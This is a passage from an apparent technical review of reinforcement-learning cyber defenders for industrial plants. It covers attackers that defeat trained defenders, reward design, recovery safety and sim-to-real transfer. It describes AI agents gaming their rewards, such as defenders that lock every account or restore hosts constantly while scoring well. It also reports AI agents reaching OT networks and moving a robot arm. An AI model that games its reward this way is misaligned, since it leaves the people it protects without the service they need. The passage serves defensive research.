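The one-compromised-machine measure is easy for an attacker to meet, because it doesn't require any disruption, or even that the machine be in a zone with a defender. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested six attackers on three networks. Every attacker compromised a machine in every episode, including those that never disrupted anything, so the measure doesn't separate stronger attackers from weaker ones. The table gives the share of episodes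 in which the best attacker of each type disrupted at least one machine.

| Network | Best RL attacker | Best language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

The RL attackers in this second study use an RL policy at both levels and, in CAGE 4, a different reward. They succeeded against the defender that had completely stopped the RL attacker in the first study, so that attacker's failure was due more to how the researchers trained it than to how good the defender was.

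The ranking of the attackers reverses on the largest network. There the RL attackers broke into machines but almost never gained full control of one, while two of the three language-model attackers often did, so the network itself did not prevent full control. If the group had tested that network's defender only against RL attackers, it would have looked nearly perfect at preventing full control. A defender's record against one kind of attacker in one simulator doesn't show that it is robust in general.

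### How far the results carry over

The learning attackers could attack the same frozen defender thousands of times, with a full reset and a score after each attempt. Few intruders would have this advantage. Repeated failures on a real network would bring in human investigators, who could change the defences.

An intruder without access to the defender might practise on a copy. Several of these defenders are public, and anyone could buy a commercial one. The intruder would also need a good model of the target network, which is harder to obtain. But access may not be necessary, because the same hand-written attack script multiplied both defenders' losses by about six, and it was written without practising on either. A competent intruder with different priorities from the script may be enough.

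All these results come from simulators in which the attacker chooses from a short list of abstract actions. Simulated attackers could be stronger than real ones, because their actions require none of the technical work of a real attack. They could also be weaker, because a real intruder isn't limited to the list and could attack the defender itself.

The scores are also an uncertain guide to harm. CAGE 4 counts every disruptive action, so the defender can lose as many points for ten hits on one machine as for one hit on each of ten machines. The attack on ten machines might do far more harm, or far less if the single machine runs a critical pump. Neither simulator models a physical process, so a score six times worse doesn't mean six times the damage to a plant. Trident's planner trains on its own tally of successes and failures rather than on the defender's score, although in CAGE 4 the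 two are strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94).

Nearly all of KEEP's additional loss under the hand-written attacker comes from disruption in the simulated network. CAGE 4 also deducts a point from the defenders for every restore, so a defender under heavier attack might lose points just by restoring more often, but these deductions make up only 7 per cent of KEEP's loss under this attacker.

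### Training defenders against stronger attackers

Masukawa and colleagues see their attacker as a way to train better defenders, but they leave that training to future work. It is the obvious next step from their results, since the four CAGE 4 defenders failed against strategies they had not been trained on.

Rice and colleagues trained the released version of KEEP further against their hand-written attacker, in three runs from different random seeds. Averaged over three evaluations each, the resulting defenders scored 26, 72 and 109 points better than the original. The attacker had added 928 points to KEEP's loss, so the best run recovered only about 12 per cent of that. Against a milder version of the attacker, one of the retrained defenders scored 70 points better than the original, but the other two scored 52 and 124 points worse.

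These results are disappointing, but they come from one defender and one training procedure, which may not suit the new attacker. Longer training, or training from scratch, might do better. Because each run used the same attacker for training and testing, even a large improvement would not have shown that the defender could cope with another new attacker.

In theory, training against one attacker at a time may fail to make a defender harder to beat. In the earlier example of a defender that can protect only one of two hosts, each round moves the defender to the host that the attacker last used, and the attacker then learns to use the other. The defender learns to stop the current attacker in every round but remains just as easy for the next one to beat. Training against a collection of past attackers works better because the defender can learn to stop the latest one without forgetting the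 others.

The evidence on whether defenders benefit from training against varied attackers is mixed. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed the graph design behind KEEP and tested it on the older CAGE-2 benchmark. A defender trained against both Meander, the exploring script, and the more direct B-line did slightly better against Meander than one trained only against Meander, apparently because the variety produced a better general policy. McFadden and colleagues found the opposite in their version of CAGE-2, where each specialist did better than the generalist against the attacker it had trained against. King and colleagues also tested their defenders against scripts not used in training. The defenders performed about as well as an earlier hierarchical defender, which is respectable but doesn't show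 special robustness.

*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4, where normally only the defenders learn, so that attackers and defenders can improve by training against each other. Among other questions, it examines whether either side's best performance suffers when both are learning. It might, because a defender that must prepare for many attackers can't exploit patterns in one attacker's behaviour.

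In the most encouraging result so far, defenders that Galinkin and colleagues trained against learning attackers also coped with an unfamiliar attacker, but that attacker followed a fixed script and couldn't adapt to them. A convincing test would train a defender against one set of adaptive attackers, freeze it, and then let a different kind of attacker learn to beat it. None of the experiments described here does this, so the claim that such training makes defenders robust is plausible but unproven.

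### How strong attackers are now

The planner in Trident is a small model, and attackers can now use far more capable ones. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on AI agents it had run in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked. They got from a compromised point on the network's perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that they moved a robot arm within minutes.

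A defender that makes one decision every 30 seconds, as in the water-tank plant, would make about 32 decisions in 16 minutes. A human team would have little time to investigate an alert and agree on a response, which strengthens the case for some automatic response in plants. However, Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these results. ExecutiveBiz reported that the company released them alongside a new product that diverts AI attackers towards decoys.

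## Rewards and responses: how a defender can harm what it protects

A fast automatic response can stop a plant just as an intruder can. How readily a learned defender uses such a response depends largely on its reward, because designers use the reward to set the penalty for an outage relative to the penalty for an intrusion.

### Turning a goal into a number

A defender has to keep the plant running and keep the intruder out, and its reward has to combine these two goals in a single number. Hicks and colleagues use −2 for a compromised host, −1 for a restore and +0.1 for no intervention. With these values, how strongly the defender must suspect a compromise to justify a restore depends on how far ahead it looks.

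Compare a restore that takes effect at once with doing nothing for *k* steps, and let *p* be the probability that an intruder holds the host. If the −2 recurs at every step, the expected rewards are

restore now: −1 + 0.1(*k* − 1)

do nothing: 0.1*k* − 2*pk*

Restoring is better when 2*pk* is greater than 1.1, which means

*p* > 0.55/*k*.

At five steps, an 11 per cent suspicion that a host is compromised is enough to justify restoring it. A defender that always acted at exactly that level would restore about eight healthy hosts for every compromised one.

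This may be sensible if a restore does half as much harm as one step of compromise. If the outage does *C* points of harm instead of 1, the threshold becomes (*C* + 0.1)/(2*k*). At five steps, a 5-point outage raises it to 51 per cent. With a 20-point outage, restoring isn't worthwhile even when the intruder is certainly there, unless the intruder would otherwise stay for more than ten steps. A defender trained with the −1 would still restore at 11 per cent. Each of those restores would lose 20.1 points and save 1.1 on average, and the training score would not reflect the loss.

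The calculation leaves out the option of waiting briefly for better evidence. Suppose the next observation will show for certain whether the host is compromised. Waiting loses 3.1 points if the intruder is there (2 for the extra step and 1.1 for the delayed restore) and none otherwise, so restoring immediately is better only when *p* exceeds 35 per cent. Better detection therefore favours waiting, even if the defender's reward stays the same.

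Mern and colleagues wrote out a full reward for their industrial network with 50 PLCs. Apart from a bonus for reaching the end of the episode, the reward for each simulated hour is

*r* = (1 − 0.05 × PLCs disrupted − 0.1 × PLCs destroyed) + 0.1 × (1 − cost of responses).

The penalty for wiping and reinstalling a server is 0.05, which the factor of 0.1 reduces to 0.005. One disrupted PLC therefore adds as much penalty in an hour as reinstalling ten servers.

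That may be a fair trade-off, but it makes the total score a poor measure of disruption. The learned defender and a baseline that chose its responses at random both kept every PLC running. The random baseline disrupted the network four times as much, with an average response cost of 0.60 compared with 0.15 for the learned defender, yet its total score was less than 4 per cent lower.

Wilson and colleagues based the ship defenders' penalties on an analysis of how the failure of each component affects a generic ship. They also penalised containing a healthy node, and the defenders could not win until every contained node was working again. The analysis is a better basis for penalties than intuition, but the penalties don't depend on whether the ship is in harbour or in a storm.

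### Policies that score well and defend nothing

A policy can also earn a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defender that locks every account. If the reward counts only compromised hosts, this policy can score very well because an intruder has no account to use, even though legitimate users can't work either.

The example is an illustration and does not come from a trained agent. However, mistakes in formulating the problem are common. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found serious errors of this kind in 17 and minor ones in 6, though many of these errors concerned states and transitions rather than rewards.

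A penalty for each response doesn't necessarily prevent such a policy. Suppose the defender loses 1 point once for locking an account, and would lose 2 points a step if an intruder were using that account. Over a long episode, the defender scores better by locking the account even on slight suspicion, because it loses no more points while the account stays locked. The penalty has to recur for as long as the outage lasts, as it does when a reward function penalises the state of being offline.

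Hicks and colleagues link this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target. They recommend also measuring what happens in the network, such as which hosts are attacked and where the defender acts. The truck defenders, for instance, habitually disabled a module before any attack, and their scores did not show it.

### Dense and sparse rewards

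Most cyber-defence simulators use *dense* rewards, which give feedback at almost every step through many penalties and bonuses. A *sparse* reward gives feedback in only a few situations. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, partly because they considered the usual dense values arbitrary. For example, the published reward for Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, deducts 10 points for isolating a node and 1 for restoring it, with no clear justification for either value.

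Scores from different rewards are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised nodes instead. They included nodes that the attacker took and the defender cleaned within the same step, which ordinary scoring misses. They ran training 25 times for each setting and tested every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The table gives results for defenders trained with PPO in Yawning Titan, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 nodes and three orders of play: attacker first, defender first and random.

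| Reward | Points per step | Average compromised nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | 10.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of these | 2.00 |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, with charges for actions | 6.21 |

Sparse rewards usually make learning harder, because an agent may rarely reach a state that earns the reward. Here every episode starts with a clean network, so the defender receives the +1 from the beginning and only has to learn how to keep receiving it. The sparse negative reward gives the defender less to learn from as it improves, because total compromise becomes rarer.

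The paper concludes that sparse rewards can also lead defenders to use costly responses sparingly, but the action counts support this only in part. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, defenders trained with either of the successful sparse rewards restored a node at all 100 steps, while those trained with the complex dense reward did so at 81.

Constant restoring was the best strategy in that setting because the attacker always entered at the same node, and neither the sparse rewards nor the count of compromised nodes included a penalty for downtime. By the break-even calculation, a restore with no penalty is worthwhile at any suspicion above zero. On a real network, this policy would keep a machine permanently restarting. When the defender moved first, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward instead placed decoys at 99 steps out of 100 and hardly ever restored anything.

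Bates and colleagues also trained defenders against B-line in MiniCAGE, a fast version of CAGE-2, where the worst outcome is the disruption of an operational server.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compromised hosts | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5 per cent of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Restores per episode | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
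| Restores of the operational server per episode | 0.4 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

The sparse positive reward led to fewer restores, and 63 of the 66 were on ordinary users' computers, where an interruption matters least. Under the standard reward, 57 of the 86 restores were on hosts in the enterprise subnet, which the attacker must cross to reach the operational server. This is because the standard reward subtracts 1 point for a restore and 0.1 points for each step a user computer is compromised, so restoring that computer takes ten steps to make up for the lost point, even when the intruder is certainly there. A compromised enterprise host loses the defender 1 point per step, so restoring it makes up for the lost point in one step.

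However, the defenders trained with the standard reward protected the operational server best. The attacker disrupted it in about one in 33 episodes, compared with about one in four under the sparse positive reward. The standard reward deducts 10 points for such a disruption, while the sparse positive reward only withholds its +1, as it does when the attacker has taken a much less important host. Bates and colleagues suggest that the defenders trained with the sparse reward had not explored enough, and that further tuning might help.

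They recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards by default. That seems reasonable for keeping a network clean, but in a plant the most important thing is to avoid disrupting the operational server, and both sparse positive rewards did worse than the standard reward on that measure.

Designers can also add frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. The method gives each state a potential Φ, such as minus the number of compromised machines, and adds

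γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward whenever the network moves from state *s* to state *s*′. Over an episode, these additions almost cancel out. A defender can't profit from letting an intruder in and then cleaning up, because the gain from cleaning only makes up for the earlier loss. Mern and colleagues based their training reward on this idea and found it critical, since their episodes last up to 5,000 steps. They left it out when they evaluated the defender. It makes learning easier, but if the underlying reward puts the wrong price on an outage, the trained defender will still aim for the wrong thing.

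### Shifting a trained defender between security goals

Priorities can change during an incident, and retraining takes time. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, adjust a defender after training to favour confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). At each step, the defender draws its action from a mixture of two policies:

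π(*a* | *o*) = (1 − α) π_RL(*a* | *o*) + α π_align(*a* | *o*).

Here π_RL is the trained policy, and π_align gives higher probability to actions that help the chosen goal. An operator can set α anywhere from 0, which leaves the trained policy unchanged, to 1, which replaces it. An adaptive version sets α to 1 while a server that matters for the goal is under attack, and to 0 otherwise.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested this in a modified CAGE-2 network of 16 hosts. The network includes an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server that the ordinary reward does not count, so protecting them competes with earning reward. The "damage" in the table is a weighted measure of the attacker's successful hits on these three servers, with 60 per cent of the weight on confidentiality. The scores are ordinary rewards over 200 steps, and scores nearer zero are better.

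| Defender | Score, confidentiality | Damage, confidentiality | Score, availability | Damage, availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained, unshaped | −588 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 |
| α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with a bonus for the goal | −723 | 0.27 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

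When shaping towards confidentiality, setting α to 0.5 more than halves the damage. Raising α to 1 reduces the damage very little further and makes the score much worse. The adaptive version performs about as well as the fixed 0.5. Shaping towards integrity helps much less, with the adaptive version reducing the damage only from 0.61 to 0.54.

With α at 1, the defender's ordinary score is worse than if it had only watched. The confidentiality defender scored 449 points below the one that watched. Restores deduct at most 1 point a step, or 200 points an episode, so they can't explain the whole gap. The attacker must also have done more harm elsewhere in the network, perhaps because the defender kept driving it off the protected servers.

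The problem gets worse as the network grows. At 61 hosts, the adaptive defender shaped towards availability scored −17,074, compared with −9,248 for only watching. For confidentiality, the adaptive defender scored −4,332 at the same size. Mujtaba and colleagues describe adaptive shaping as a practical balance between the goals, which holds for confidentiality but not for availability in a large network.

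In the 16-host network, retraining with a bonus gave the best results for both confidentiality and availability. The researchers report that this approach collapsed as the network grew. At 61 hosts, the retrained confidentiality defender chose a confidentiality-aligned action on 6 per cent of steps, down from 90 per cent. Even so, damage with this defender was 0.35, close to the 0.32 with the adaptive defender and well below the 0.61 with the unshaped one. With the retrained availability defender, damage was no lower than with the unshaped one.

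"Availability" also has a narrow meaning in these results. The damage measure counts only hits by the attacker, so a server that the defender takes down for a restore doesn't count as unavailable. A defender could restore the front-end server at every step and still score very well. None of the three goals covers safety, which comes first in operational technology.

### What a response does to the process

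None of the rewards described so far, including Le and Stadler's, contains a water level, temperature or pressure, yet whether a response is safe can depend entirely on such quantities.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied what happens after a plant has detected an attack. They used software copies of the controllers from three testbeds: a small factory, a water treatment plant and a chemical plant. In each scenario, detection cut off the attacker's access and an automated agent carried out the plant's recovery procedure. Recovery failed in 392 of the 517 scenarios. In 222 of these, the procedure could no longer reach a safe state in time, and in the other 170 the recovery itself broke another safety limit.

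Recovery failed three times in four because Abbas and colleagues searched for attacks that would leave too little room for it. When they ran attacks from two existing generators, which don't search for this, only 7 and 8 per cent led to such failures. The failures still show what a defender's model has to include.

Delay is the simplest problem. In one water treatment scenario, the tank overflows at a level of 100 and has reached 96 when recovery begins. The agent correctly closes the inlet valve, but the valve takes about three seconds to close and the water keeps rising by 1.5 units a second, so the level passes 100 before the valve has shut. Across the failed scenarios, the median time left at detection was 5 seconds in the factory, 7 in the water plant and 18 in the chemical plant, and the maximum was 45. The water-tank defender makes one decision every 30 seconds, so it could use up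 all the remaining time waiting to make its next one.

Other failures come from connections between parts of the process. When the chemical reactor overheats, the procedure increases cooling and vents gas to a scrubber, which neutralises it. If the reactor is already under stress, the extra gas can overload the scrubber, so that toxic gas escapes. The order of responses also matters, because the scrubber has to keep working while the reactor vents. A defender that reset both controllers together could disable the scrubber just when the plant needed it. In the factory, even an emergency stop can be a hazard, because a robot that halts abruptly may drop the part it is carrying.

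Abbas and colleagues also did an offline analysis of the steam boiler at a working fertiliser plant, using its control program, recovery rules and 12 days of operating records. In the scenario they found, the recovery procedure worked as its designers intended, but the water level kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. Nobody would have been in danger, but the attacker would still have stopped production. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance so that recovery starts earlier and includes a check that the valves respond.

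Earlier alarms, limits on how fast equipment can change, and more gradual recovery steps reduced the failures in the testbeds from 392 to 111.

These recovery procedures adjust valves, feeds and speeds. Resetting a controller is cruder, because for a while nothing may be controlling the process. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, worked out when this is safe. In their design, a separate hardware timer regularly restarts the controller from a clean, read-only copy of its software, which removes any intruder. Before setting the timer, the system checks two things:

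1. From now until the restart has finished, the plant must stay within its safe limits, even if an intruder has full control of it.
2. After the restart, a simple backup controller must be able to keep the plant within those limits and bring it to a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely.

If *x* is the present state of the plant, δ the time until the restart and *T*ᵣ the time the restart takes, the first condition is

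Reach(*x*, δ + *T*ᵣ) ⊆ *S*,

where Reach is the set of all states an intruder could drive the plant into by then, and *S* is the set of safe states. If no value of δ satisfies both conditions, the backup controller stays in charge, with the network connections off, until the plant has moved further from danger.

Abdi and colleagues tested this on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. They report that restarts have a negligible effect on availability in slow systems such as temperature control, and a larger effect in unstable systems such as aircraft. The guarantee also requires accurate sensors, so it fails if an attacker can jam them.

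The harm a reset does can vary widely even within a single plant, such as the one with the water treatment tank. The tank's normal level is 80, so if the inlet stayed open during a reset and the water rose by 1.5 units a second, the tank would overflow after about 13 seconds. At a tenth of that rate, it would take more than two minutes. A 30-second reset would cause a flood at the faster rate and do no harm at the slower one, yet a fixed penalty of 1 or 3 points would be the same for both. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on resets would help only if the defender knew the water level, and the water-tank defender receives only packet counts.

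## From the simulator to a working plant

Even without the danger, a working plant would be a poor place to train a defender, because attacks are so rare that years could pass with almost nothing to learn from. A simulator can start a new attack whenever one is needed, and it runs much faster than the plant.

A defender trained in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, and a real plant behaves differently. Researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. The costs of Le and Stadler's defender were already higher in emulation than in simulation, and an emulated plant still differs from a real one.

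### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss how to build better training environments. Hicks and colleagues turned the discussion into a framework that divides the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated and real networks, including their hosts, users and attackers. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn a network into a reinforcement learning (RL) problem, because they have to divide continuous activity into steps and choose the observations, actions and reward.

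A defender trained in the plant itself would have no virtualisation gap but would still have a modelling gap, because someone would have to decide how often it acts and which signals it receives. Training in a perfect copy of the plant therefore doesn't guarantee that a defender will work in the real one.

The framework covers computer networks in general, so the industrial examples in this table are only illustrations.

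| Part of the gap | What a simulator might assume | What might happen in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: hosts | Scanning a controller is harmless | A scan makes old equipment stop or move |
| Virtualisation: users | Engineers do maintenance at random times | Contractors reprogram dozens of controllers during one annual shutdown |
| Virtualisation: threats | The intruder tampers as soon as possible | The intruder waits for months |
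| Modelling: timing | A reset finishes before the next decision | A reset takes minutes while the process carries on |
| Modelling: observations | A flag shows that a controller is compromised | The defender has only traffic counts and sensor readings |
| Modelling: actions | A reset always works | Staff have to switch to manual control first, and the reset may fail |
| Modelling: reward | Every reset has the same penalty | The harm depends on the water level |

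A policy can come to rely on such simplifications. If scanning carries no penalty in the simulator, a defender may learn to scan every controller at every step. This would score well in training but could stop equipment in a plant, and the simulator would not reveal the problem.

Hicks and colleagues use the term "magic" observations for information taken directly from the simulator that no real instrument could supply, such as a list of compromised hosts. They also warn against the opposite mistake of giving the defender less information than a human operator would have. The water-tank defender receives no magic observations, but it has less information than a plant's operators because it can't see the tank levels.

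The framework is a useful checklist, but it rests on expert judgement and doesn't measure how much each part of the gap between simulator and plant matters. It also has no separate category for the physical process. Its main advice on hosts is to run real software on virtual machines, which reproduces a controller's network behaviour better than abstract rules do but doesn't reproduce how the water behaves.

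### Steps and clock time

The water-tank model has no delays, but in a plant alerts arrive late and responses take time. Even small delays can reverse the outcome. In the model, a direct attack gains access to a host at 90 seconds and corrupts a tank at 150. A defender that detects the access immediately can reset the host by 120 seconds and prevent the damage. If the alert takes 30 seconds to arrive and the reset takes another 45 to lock the intruder out, the same choice takes effect at 165 seconds, 15 seconds after the tank is corrupted.

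A slow response also complicates the next decision. Suppose a reset takes 90 seconds and is still running at the defender's next turn. The traffic may look as suspicious as before. A policy trained with instant resets has learned that suspicious traffic after a reset means the intruder is back, so it may order another reset and prolong the outage.

The Markov assumption fails here because what happens next depends on a response that the defender ordered earlier, which the model's state doesn't include. The simplest remedy is to add recent responses to the state. With seven possible responses and resets that last up to three steps, this multiplies the number of states by 7³ = 343, so the water-tank model grows from 7,500 states to about 2.6 million.

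Duration affects the scoring too. If a response takes *k* steps, its value is

*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₜ₊ₖ + γᵏ*V*(*b*ₜ₊ₖ),

but a simulator with instant responses counts only the first reward before moving on to *V*, the estimate of future reward. A corrupted tank adds 10 points of cost per step. If resetting it takes four steps instead of one, the plant loses about 30 points more, which is ten times the 3-point penalty for the reset. A defender that trained on instant resets would have too little reason to keep the intruder away from the tanks in the first place.

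Shorter steps would represent delays more accurately but would make learning harder. With one-second steps, the water-tank defender would make 30 times as many decisions, and the damage from a bad one might appear hundreds of steps later. Training in episodes also limits the defender to attacks that last at most 50 minutes, so it never learns about an intruder who waits a month before acting.

Hicks and colleagues consider timing an open challenge and recommend simulators in which actions vary in length, overlap and have delayed effects, and in which some events happen regardless of what the defender does. Their example is R3ACE, which runs in continuous time and moves from event to event, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

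### A defender on a 37-machine network

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested simulator-trained defenders on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines. The network ran in Crate, a cyber range (an emulated environment for security exercises) that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains. It represented the network of a fictional organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and records salaries. All the earlier tests of this kind that the researchers found used fewer than ten hosts.

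The defender is a graph neural network that takes as input a database of facts about the network's hosts, their connections and their alerts. "Inductive" means that it should work on networks it has not trained on.

The defenders trained for 2 million simulated steps against varied attackers, with different entry points and network layouts. The researchers then ran them in the cyber range without further training. Every 30 seconds, a defender could power off a machine or block its traffic with other parts of the network. An automated tool attacked for two hours, either heading for the payroll server (the "Guided" attacker) or choosing targets more randomly (the "Exploratory" attacker). Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

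At every step, a defender lost points for each machine the attacker fully controlled and for each machine the defender had shut down or cut off. The table gives average scores with the simulated staff present.

| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Trained on perfect alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |
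| Trained on alerts with 1% errors | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| People with experience of log analysis | −2,875 | −2,956 |

The defender that trained on imperfect alerts beat the hand-written rule against both attackers, a modest achievement because the rule responds to every alert. Against the Guided attacker, the best automated defender lost twice as many points as one that did nothing. Even human defenders did no better than doing nothing, because this attacker took few valuable machines and most responses did more harm than they prevented.

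Against the Exploratory attacker, the best defender beat doing nothing by about 2,300 points on average, but its scores varied enormously. With only about eight episodes per combination, the standard error of its average is roughly 1,700 points. It had a similar lead in the runs without simulated staff, so the lead is probably not due to luck alone. The human defenders did far better, although only two of the five faced this attacker.

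False alerts were the main weakness. Against the Guided attacker, the simulated staff's ordinary work increased the best defender's loss by about 80 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the resulting loss came from the defender's own responses. With staff present, the false-alert rate was 3.3 per cent for each type of attack step, over three times the rate in training.

There was little sign of this in the simulator. In the group's earlier tests in *The MAL Simulator*, training on imperfect alerts improved a defender's score by only about 3 per cent when it faced imperfect alerts. In the cyber range, the same training reduced the loss by 40 per cent against one attacker and 56 per cent against the other. A designer who relied on the simulator might have concluded that this training was hardly worth doing.

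The study is weaker evidence that the defender can handle unfamiliar networks in general. The researchers varied the emulated network only by removing some of three hosts, none of which was on the Guided attacker's route. These removals made no significant difference to the scores.

Their account of what went wrong along the way is just as informative, particularly about the modelling of actions:

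- The defender assumed that its responses always worked, but some never ran, for instance because a message queue was full.
- The first version of the traffic block also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer detect anything on it.
- Simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.
- The attack tool stopped working properly for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders until they compared them with doing nothing.

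Plant operators would have good reason to switch a machine back on, since they may need it to control the process. The study involved only office computers, and both of its responses would be drastic in operational technology (OT). Plant traffic is regular, so it might produce fewer false alerts, but maintenance would still cause some.

### Learning inside the network

Another approach is to train the defender in the kind of network where it will work. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) did this in an emulated office network of eight hosts running real software. They call it an "operational network", but its users and attackers were scripts.

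To get more out of each interaction with the network, their method learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next observation and reward. Most of the practice then takes place inside this model. Training repeats four stages:

1. The current policy defends eight copies of the network for one episode each, and the system records what happens.
2. The world model trains on the recordings.
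3. The policy practises on imagined sequences of events that the world model generates.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to favour choices that led to good imagined outcomes.

An episode lasts 100 steps of five seconds, or about eight minutes. In the three days of training, the eight copies could complete at most about 4,100 episodes, or 410,000 steps. The water-tank defender used 12 times as many steps. Even 410,000 steps would take 24 days of almost continuous attack on a single plant, with its network restored from a saved copy after each episode, and no plant could allow that.

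The world model also separates what the defender can influence, *z*, from background user activity, *u*. With *a* as the defender's action, it predicts them as

*p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) and *p*(*u*ₜ | *u*ₜ₋₁).

The second prediction doesn't depend on the defender's action, so training is less likely to attribute alerts to a response when a user caused them by logging in at the same moment. A third component summarises the attacker's recent behaviour.

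Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that the separation isn't exact, because isolating or rebooting a host ends users' sessions. It would be even less exact in a plant, because much of the background traffic there comes from the physical process and its controllers, and a reset directly changes both.

The defender faced two scripted attackers in testing. The Avoidant attacker withdraws from a host at any sign of a decoy, and the Enticed attacker tolerates such signs if the target is valuable. Scores nearer zero are better. Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a world model, had the same training time as the defender.

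| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model only, without the two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No response | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer halved Rainbow's losses. A little under half of the improvement came from the world model alone, and the rest came from separating out user activity and modelling the attacker. The full version's attacker component trained on a record of the attacker's true actions, which a real network couldn't provide. The version with only the world model beat Rainbow without that record.

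All the learning defenders in this comparison trained in the emulated network, so the results don't show whether training there is better than training in a simulator and transferring the policy. They do show that a world model makes better use of scarce data. On transfer, Du and Kiekintveld cite only an earlier success rate of 66 per cent for policies transferred from CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE benchmarks, to its matching emulator.

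Training on real software taught the defender to isolate a host rather than reboot it when the two actions were otherwise equally good. Isolation took less than one second and reboots took two to six, so a slow reboot could still be running when the next decision was due. The defender could not have learned this preference from a simulator with instant responses.

While the defender was still unsure which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting hosts. This annoys users in an office, but in a plant it could repeatedly cut operators off from the process. Du and Kiekintveld did not test the defender against unfamiliar or adaptive attackers, and they leave moving it to a production network to future work.

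### Moving a policy between simulators

A policy that fails when moved from one simulator to another is unlikely to work in a plant. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) tested moves between simulators, but with attacking agents rather than defending ones.

Researchers trained an attacker in the simulator Cyberwheel and ran it in another, NetSecGame, without retraining. The simulators describe hosts and actions differently, so they wrote a translator that converts both into a common description based on the stages of an attack. They also tried adding an encoder, a neural network that reduces the remaining statistical differences. It is trained until a second network can no longer classify observations by simulator.

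| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translator or encoder | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An attacker that chose its actions at random won 0.2 per cent of the time in NetSecGame, so some skill clearly transferred. With the encoder, the attacker's win rate fell from 60.5 to 45.2 per cent, three-quarters of its original level. But the translator alone did at least as well in NetSecGame, and the drop was smaller with the encoder only because the attacker's initial win rate was much lower.

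In CyberBattleSim, a less similar simulator, the attacker won all 20 test episodes with the encoder and none with the translator alone. Those episodes all used one simple chain of machines.

Saika and colleagues also compared transferred attackers with one native to an emulated network, but only by how often each chose each type of action. The transferred attackers were more similar to the native one than the original attacker was, with divergences of 0.085 and 0.087 compared with 0.111 (0 means identical). This doesn't show that they would succeed, because an agent can choose the right mix of actions but take them in the wrong order or against the wrong machines. Saika and colleagues leave full tests in emulation to future work.

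An attacking agent that won 99 per cent of the time in one simulator won less than half the time in a fairly similar one. Defending agents might transfer even less well. An attacker usually finds out whether its action worked, but a defender has to infer what the intruder did from imperfect alerts, which may differ more between networks than the attacker's feedback does.

### Tests on physical equipment

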